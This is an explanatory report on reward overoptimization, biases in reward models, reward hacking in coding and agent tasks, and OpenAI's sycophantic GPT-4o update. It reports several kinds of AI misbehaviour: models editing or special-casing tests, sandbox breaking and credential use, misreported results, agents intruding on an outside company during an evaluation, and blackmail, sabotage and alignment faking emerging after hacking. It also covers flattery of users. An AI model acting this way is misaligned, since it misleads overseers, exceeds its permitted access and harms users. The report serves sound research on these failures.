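Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above average. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, so the data can identify nothing better than the best of those. A KL divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as choosing among e^K candidates. The smaller of these two limits determines the gain.

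In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. The returns on data are therefore poor, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The formula also suggests optimizing until the KL divergence, K, is about log(pM). If p were 1, that would be about 6 for the smaller dataset and 13 for the larger. Optimizing less misses improvements that the data could support, and optimizing more risks overoptimization.

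Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, 33.6% of which contradicted the gold model's ranking. The same trend appeared, with a slightly looser fit, so a judge that often contradicts itself makes comparisons less informative but doesn't change the basic pattern.

At Apple, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for the gain in average reward when training reaches the ideal solution π ∝ π_base · exp(β r):

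gain = (1/β) · (KL(π‖π_base) + KL(π_base‖π)).

The second term in the brackets measures the divergence in the opposite direction. They present the formula as a correction to the claim that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula and the square-root rule agree when rewards are normally distributed, because both divergences then equal β²σ²/2 and the gain is σ√(2K), as in the formula by Aouad and colleagues. For other distributions, the square root is only approximate. In tests on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, but two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short.

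Their analysis also explains why strong optimization makes proxy error so much worse. If the proxy overrates a response, the ideal solution multiplies that response's weight by e^(β × error). An error of 1 point gives the response 2.7 times the weight it should have when β = 1, and 148 times when β = 5.

Making a proxy more accurate on a fixed test set may not prevent overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to imitate a gold model's choices between short stories, then used each judge to train a story writer. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on existing stories than judges that answered at once, but the judges that answered at once produced writers with higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%, yet the gold rating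 of the writer it trained peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point, a writer trained with the untrained version of that judge had a rating of 542. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judges differently, so reasoning may not explain the gap between them. For the measurement test, though, a "more accurate reward" has to mean one that stays accurate on the responses that training produces.

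Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same divergence with an AI judge that checks answers against a list of criteria. They compared its verdicts with those of three leading models. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the stronger judge, judges who weren't given the criteria preferred the model from before training, partly because training had made its answers more complete but less accurate and concise. The stronger judge made fewer grading errors, but the criteria still left out things that mattered.

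Developers can also collect fresh labels as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add b·d·log k to the gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

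### Why averaging reward models differs from combining people

Developers commonly defend against overoptimization by training several reward models on the same comparisons and combining their scores. This method, called an ensemble, resembles voting, but it combines several estimates of one judge's opinion rather than the preferences of different people.

Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the proxies' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n and clean labels, all three methods prevented overoptimization. With 25% of labels flipped, only the lowest score and the penalized average still did. In reinforcement learning, those two also needed a small KL penalty.

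Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging n independently trained reward models shrinks the gap to ideal training in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 models leave about a tenth of the gap that one leaves. The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average for every response. If all the models overrate the same thing, adding more will not help.

Real reward models do share errors. If each of J models has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

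σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts it only to 60%, and no number of models can get it below 50%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

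*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied ensembles of reward models trained on human ratings. On a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the optimized output above the starting model's 85.3% of the time with one reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. But on a dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from 8% in the rated data to about 50%, because the reward models in the ensemble all gave lists higher scores.

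Changing how the scores are combined may do little about such errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared the plain average of five judges' scores with five alternatives, including taking the lowest score and weighting the judges by how their errors correlate. None reliably selected better answers than the average did. The test was limited, because the answering model solved only 3% of the math problems used. They also proved that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone, so developers need some outside check on quality.

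Averaging reward models is useful because they all estimate the same quantity. If one model gives a response 3 points and another gives it 1, at least one of them is wrong. In the Pell Grant example, the two income groups valued the information differently, and both could be right. Averaging their values means deciding how much each group counts, and surveying more users would only make the average more precise. Using the lowest score protects against a reward model that overrates a bad response, but if the scores came from people, the person who liked a response least would set its score.

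## Surface features that reward models overvalue, from length to goblins

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. Staff checked the model for verbal tics, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin", which a safety researcher had come across a few times. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one reward signal. It is an unusually well-documented case of a deployed model overusing a surface feature, a property such as length, formatting or word choice that can change without making an answer better.

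### From a playful personality to goblins everywhere

A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI gives no starting rate, and the numbers didn't look alarming at the time. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 a few months later, which provided the useful clue. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option came with an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

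This doesn't prove that training was at fault, since a prompt asking for playful language might produce goblins by itself. So OpenAI took answers that its models wrote during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher, though OpenAI doesn't say by how much.

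OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The same network answers every prompt, so a habit learned under one prompt can carry over to others. The habit probably spread further because OpenAI uses some answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

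In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit no longer depended on the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction OpenAI added for Codex, its coding tool, which forbids talk of these creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

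As far as OpenAI has disclosed, no one voted on whether the model should mention goblins, so another aggregation rule would not have helped. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human ratings, an AI judge or something else. Even if human raters enjoyed the creatures, a panel of identical raters with that taste would have produced the same habit, so disagreement wasn't the cause. Clearer instructions might have helped a little. The line in Codex only patched a model that was already trained, but telling a judge to ignore creature words might have prevented the problem.

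The answer to the measurement test is yes, because a reward for playfulness that gave no extra credit for creatures would have avoided the failure. But OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming, and the fault becomes obvious only across thousands of answers. A reward that perfectly matched people's taste in individual answers could therefore still have produced too many goblins.

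### Where reward models and people diverge

Researchers can separate proxy error from rater bias by showing the same responses to reward models and to people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in each pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers ran the same comparisons on four reward models, all trained on one public dataset, and on three commercial chatbots acting as judges.

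| Feature added | Reward models favor the version with it | People favor the version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| List structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Flattery | Less often than people | About 50% |

The gaps for length and jargon are signs of proxy error. The reward models showed almost no preference for or against jargon, while people rejected it about four times in five. The likely cause is the training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, perhaps because expert answers tend to contain both jargon and substance. A reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself, and the error appears when a rewrite adds jargon without substance.

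For lists, however, the reward models agreed with people. In the training data, too, when only one response had structure, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. If a developer prefers prose, this is rater bias, and neither predicting the raters better nor changing the voting rule would remove it. On flattery, the reward models were no worse than people, but the chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time.

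The reward models look worse pair by pair than in the overall rates. They contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in 40.6% on flattery, even though the overall rates there were similar. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts. On length, the published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six, so a second panel would probably have reversed many of the verdicts. The differences in overall rates are therefore better evidence of a systematic error.

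In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They selected pairs in which the user preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. Five reward models agreed with the user 32.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Individual models ranged from 20% to 51%. This selection makes the models look worse than they are on ordinary pairs, because if users generally like longer answers, a reward model that had learned this correctly would still get many of the exceptions wrong.

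A model can learn to exploit the gap during training. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), a model trained against one reward model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers. AI judges scored it highest of all the models trained this way, but human annotators consistently ranked it low and often disliked its verbosity.

### Tastes that raters share

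People also reward some of these features. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analyzed 10,000 comparisons, each labeled by two experts, two non-experts and an AI annotator. The human annotators tended to choose well-formatted and verbose answers, though less strongly than the AI did. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people chose the longer version only a third of the time. The results probably differ because longer answers usually contain more information, while the longer versions in that experiment added little except words.

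The closest parallel to the goblins with human raters is chatbots' overuse of words like "delve". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how two versions of a small Llama model continued nearly 10,000 biomedical abstracts. One version had only basic training. The other, which also had instruction and preference training, used "underscore" 29 times as often and "nuanced" 84 times as often. The researchers then asked 400 people to choose between abstracts of similar length. They recruited mostly in Africa because companies often hire raters in the Global South. After exclusions for careless answers, 52.4% of the choices went to the abstract with more of the overused words.

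That preference is real but tiny. In a Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1, which would multiply the odds of the favored abstract by 1.1 at β = 1 and by 2.6 at β = 10. A gap that small is unlikely to produce a 29-fold increase unless optimization was extremely strong or the preference training exaggerated what raters liked. Other differences between the two versions of the model may also have contributed. Raters' taste doesn't seem to explain "nuanced" at all, because participants chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word.

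Juzek and Ward also point out that the people who rate text and the people who complain about "delve" may be different groups. A developer could respond by hiring raters who are more like its users, without changing the aggregation rule.

### Correcting the score

If proxy error is the cause, a developer should be able to reduce the bias without collecting new votes or counting the old ones differently. Liu and colleagues did so by editing only the last layer of each reward model, which turns its internal representation of a response into a score. Agreement with the selected Arena votes rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. They also used one of the reward models to train a small Qwen model. Its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original scores, but only to 285 with the edited ones. An AI judge rated the answers from the edited version slightly better.

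Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which they had rewritten the rejected response to include an unwanted feature. When they did this for length, jargon and vagueness together, reward models favored the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, and their rate of favoring jargon fell to about 23%, close to the human rate. A separate correction for lists raised conflicts with the human majority from 12.6% to 17.3%, because people liked the lists that the correction taught reward models to penalize.

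Correcting a reward model's preference for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick a correct solution to a school math problem over an incorrect one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words in one condition and 477 in the other. An older reward model did better when the correct solution was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when it was long, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer instead.

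Removing one bias may also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty while training a small Llama model. Its answers got shorter, but it expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither the rise in confidence nor the loss of accuracy occurred without the penalty. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. To pass the measurement test, developers therefore need to retrain the language model and check several features, including accuracy.

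### Could near-duplicates explain the length bias?

A social choice theorist could reasonably reply that the way preferences are combined may explain the length bias. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, most people preferred the shorter answer while the reward models favored the longer one. A Borda-style fit can override a majority in this way when the data contain near-duplicates, and Halpern and colleagues count responses that differ only in verbosity as near-duplicates.

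The earlier example with options A, B and C shows how this could happen. If A is a concise answer, B a long one and C a single line, adding a reworded copy of the single line puts the long answer first, although 60% of raters still prefer the concise one. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* demonstrates a similar switch with descriptions of Paris. The researchers used an AI model to simulate three kinds of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance got the highest reward at first, but after the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art did. The researchers caution that the experiment doesn't show how often such copies cause trouble in practice.

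No published study appears to have traced a measured length or style bias to near-duplicates. The nearest evidence is a remark in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that, in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious cues such as text format. This connects conflicting judgments to a style bias, but the paper gives no figures for the effect. Specifying the preference behind each pair could avoid the problem, which supports giving clearer instructions at least as much as changing the voting rule.

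*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that language models give similar answers to open-ended questions, so near-copies should be common. It also found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed. Clone sensitivity could contribute to this mismatch, but such answers are also harder to rank.

Other evidence suggests the voting rule can't be the whole explanation. Fein and colleagues compared two reward models of the same size, built with the same training pipeline on different base models. They measured how well the confidence each model rewarded matched whether it could identify the right answer, and found correlations of 0.18 and 0.35. Because the models shared a pipeline, a different way of combining votes is unlikely to have caused the gap, though this test concerned confidence rather than length.

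A direct test would fit a standard reward model and a clone-weighted one to the same human comparisons, then check whether the weighting reduces the preference for long answers. Researchers could repeat the test with comparisons from a single rater. In that case, near-copies should not bias the reward model, given enough data and a rater who fits the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model still favored length more than the rater did, the cause would be proxy error.

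## Reward hacking in coding and agent tasks

Developers also train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code or solving a math problem, and use the program's score as the reward. Wang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It uses no ratings, so there are no preferences to combine.

Reward hacking here means earning that score without doing the task, although some researchers use the term for any exploitation of a faulty reward.

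### How a test suite can reward a fake solution

Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a whole number is prime, and the test suite runs it on 7, 8, 9 and 11. A real solution looks for divisors. Another program special-cases the tests by storing the correct answers for those four numbers and returning "not prime" for all others. It is wrong about 13, but the suite doesn't test 13, so both programs pass and earn a reward of 1.

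The formula for ideal training, π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)), predicts how common each program becomes. Suppose the starting model writes a real solution 10% of the time, a special-cased one 1% of the time, and a failing program otherwise. With β = 5 and a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, training multiplies the weight of every passing program by e^5, or about 148. Real solutions rise to 86% and special-cased ones to 9%. On a harder task, where the starting model writes a real solution only 0.1% of the time, the same training produces 6% real solutions and 57% special-cased ones. Both kinds of program earn the same reward, so special-cased ones are more common on the harder task only because the starting model writes them ten times as often as real solutions.

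If the developers add a hidden test on 13 and require a program to pass every test, the special-cased program scores 0 and training makes programs like it rarer.

In practice too, a small share of hacks in the training data can be enough to teach a model to hack. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a training environment that records both whether a program passes its tests and whether its mathematics is correct, which lets them count hacks directly. They fine-tuned open-weight models on another model's solutions. When 1% of those solutions were hacks, the models learned to hack, and later reinforcement learning made them hack more often and on other kinds of tasks.

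### How often models do it

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on its AI research tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions one case in which a model interfered with the timing function to manipulate the scoring. Such cases are hard to count on ordinary benchmarks, because a successful hack and a real solution get the same score.

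Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took 349 tasks that involved fixing real software from the benchmark SWE-bench and 103 shorter programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. An AI model then altered the tests to contradict the written description of each task. In the prime number example, a test might require the code to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the description, to stop if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed must have broken the instructions.

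GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On the shorter problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, which Zhong and colleagues suggest may be because even a shortcut requires understanding the code.

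The models weren't rewarded during these tests, so the benchmark measures their tendency to cheat but not how it arose. A few of the apparent cheats may have been honest misreadings. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, made one change that contradicted the description and defended it as "backward compatibility", and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

Those models are now more than a year old, and the newest ones do much better on some measures. Anthropic tested its models in over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by going outside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%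 and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. An outside researcher tested whether such suspicion could affect behavior in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). In a task built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When it was told at the start of the prompt that the environment measured agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same notice lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

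On a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next-lowest rate. peralice first thought the remaining cases were grading errors, then found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Models also reason about how they will be scored. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 tracks how often the model reasoned about a grader that its prompt hadn't mentioned. It did so in most long coding tasks from the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate hardly rose during training. Anthropic thinks most of these cases did not involve gaming the grader. In August 2026, METR reported a more serious case, in which agents broke into an outside company's systems during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. The agents seemed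 to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

### What else a model learns from hacking

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking in training can lead to broader misconduct. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned the exploits, and then in other settings they reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

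Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and put hints about the possible hacks in the prompt. A correct program could not pass the tests, so reinforcement learning rewarded little except hacks. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time.

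The researchers then placed the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. An AI auditor also probed the models in a wide range of conversations. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where they never learned to.

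The same kind of spread occurred when Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1, a commercial model. Some of its computer-use training tasks accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and the model began to do similar things in tasks outside that training set. Anthropic audited all of its computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. The lower sandbox rate for Mythos 5.2 is consistent with this fix, though other parts of its training may also have changed.

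### Better tests and clearer instructions

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating. One was hiding the tests, which makes the score a better measure of whether a program follows the description, so it is relevant to the measurement test. The other changes in the table are relevant to the instruction test.

| Change | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | SWE-bench | GPT-5 54% | Near zero |
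| Strictest prompt instead of the loosest | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 92%, o3 over 85% | GPT-5 1%, o3 33% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 66%, Opus 4.1 55% | GPT-5 54%, Opus 4.1 50% |
| Let the model stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 54%, o3 49% | GPT-5 9%, o3 12% |

Hiding the tests also made the models do worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved normal performance and stopped models from editing them, but did not stop special-casing. Feedback involves a similar trade-off. When models could resubmit after failing, their average pass rate on the solvable SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%.

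The big drop on the shorter problems shows that wording can matter a lot. The strictest prompt told models to stop and explain the problem if they found a faulty test. The loosest prompt asked them to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so part of the cheating came from contradictory instructions. But the next-loosest prompt didn't ask them to pass the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time.

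Clearer instructions have also increased reward hacking in at least one case. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, gives hacking rates on impossible tasks with and without a prompt against hacking. On coding problems, the prompt lowered the rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On computer-use tasks, it lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%.

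Vague instructions can't explain all of this. Every prompt that Zhong and colleagues compared on the shorter problems included an instruction in capital letters not to modify the tests. Their SWE-bench instructions contained the same ban, yet Claude models still cheated there mainly by editing the tests. In peralice's experiment, the added line didn't say what counted as cheating, yet Fable 5.2 cheated far less, so it could probably already distinguish the behavior people wanted. Missing instructions better explain a milder incident in Anthropic's system card, in which Fable 5.1 read files outside an evaluator's sandbox. Anthropic says the case illustrates that models use every available tool when nobody has explained the limits of a task.

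MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in its tasks, a method called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny used the same wording, including the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. This is probably because models associate hacking with misconduct, and permission weakens that association. The answer to the instruction test is therefore "yes" for the wider misconduct and "no" for the hacking itself. Training on a version of the tasks with the loopholes patched prevented both.

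The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. They also tried to teach a model the idea behind the prompt in advance, by training it on about 56,000 AI-written documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favorably of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents or the permissive prompt.

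### Is reward hacking a failure of aggregation?

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du claim that reward hacking is an aggregation failure, based on the theorem linking Bradley-Terry fits to Borda count. That theorem doesn't apply to test suites, which involve no human comparisons or fitted scores, and An and Du never discuss rewards from tests.

The list of four memorized answers would still pass the prime number tests if every developer and user had identical preferences, so by the agreement test, the failure does not come from how preferences are combined. The rule test does not apply, because there are no votes to count differently. Shapira and colleagues call this kind of fault a specification failure.

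A test suite checks only a program's outputs, so it gives a real solution and a list of memorized answers the same score. The claim could cover this case if "hidden context" meant anything that matters but that the reward leaves out. That would describe the problem correctly, but the problem is missing information. A developer working alone would face it too, and would solve it with hidden tests or by reading the code.

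A more promising reading treats each test as a voter. An and Du write that machine learning systems combine signals from "multiple agents or sources", and the way developers combine tests can matter. Suppose a program that special-cases the visible tests passes all nine of them but fails the one hidden test. It earns 0.9 if the reward is the share of tests passed, but nothing if it must pass all ten. Similarly, if eight of ten tests check the same easy case, a program that handles only that case earns 0.8, and giving those eight tests less weight would lower that reward.

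In these examples, a different rule for combining measurements does reduce the reward for a hack, but nobody's preferences are in conflict. The rule helps only when at least one test catches the hack. If a program passes every test by special-casing, or an agent has rewritten the tests, every test result favors the hack, and any rule that respects unanimity rewards it.

Graders that read the code can provide the missing information. Zhong and colleagues asked two AI models to look for cheating in records of the impossible SWE-bench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 caught at most 50% of it and Claude Opus 4 at most 65%. If their misses were independent, rejecting any program that either model flagged would catch up to 82.5%. If Sonnet 4 caught only cases that Opus 4 also caught, the limit would stay at 65%. The models are likely to share some errors, since an excuse such as backward compatibility could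 mislead both.

Giving every grader a veto also increases the share of genuine solutions that are rejected. If five graders each wrongly reject 5% of genuine solutions, and their errors are independent, together they reject 23%. Developers therefore have to choose a rule for combining graders, but they can check that choice against the fact of whether the program does the task.

Test suites can also hide disagreements between people. Two maintainers of a program may want it to behave differently in the same case, and whoever writes the test decides for both. Choosing tests more fairly could change what the model learns to do. But if the model writes code that works only on the chosen tests, neither maintainer gets a working program.

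## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used those ratings as a training reward for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This reward drew on many people's judgments, unlike one based on a test suite, so combining them badly could have caused the failure.

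### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

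The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

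Before the launch, the model did well on most offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and measured their reactions. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their doubts. OpenAI launched the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

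The testers' warnings may have been clearer than suggested by OpenAI's account, which says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in *The New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Four said users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

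### Three diagnoses

Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, describes the failure as partly "bog-standard over-optimization". OpenAI seems to have trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Lambert thinks this reward was too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning tends to maximize whichever reward is simplest. He also thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it improved its tests. OpenAI's admission that it had no launch test for sycophancy directly supports this second point. The evidence for over-optimization is thinner, because OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" but published no over-optimization curves like those of Gao and colleagues.

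OpenAI's statement that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" can be read as describing an aggregation failure. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, while the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on the thumbs reward. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β = 5, the trained model gives the candid answer 88% of the time with the first weights and 27% with the second. This drop comes entirely from the weights, since the accuracy of both rewards and the users' preferences stay the same.

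According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's internal investigation also found that its teams had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI restored a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also called too sycophantic. That version predated the thumbs reward, though OpenAI may already have used thumbs data in other ways.

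The third diagnosis is that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measure whether people like an answer when they read it, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is good for them. OpenAI gave this explanation first, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days before the longer report, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Will Depue, a member of its technical staff, made the same point on X, according to VentureBeat. The longer report also supports this diagnosis, since OpenAI acknowledges there that its A/B tests lacked the signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail.

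Later research shows that people can prefer a model that doesn't benefit them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a 2026 study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people up to 28% less willing to apologize or work to resolve a conflict, but they still preferred the sycophantic models.

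### A controlled version at Meta

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't isolate the effect of the thumbs reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a more controlled experiment at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give an answer a heart, or "Love", reaction. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, varying only the weight on the Love reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

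| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained for Love reactions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version that gave these reactions the most weight sometimes said goodbye in reply to every message. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to end conversations early.

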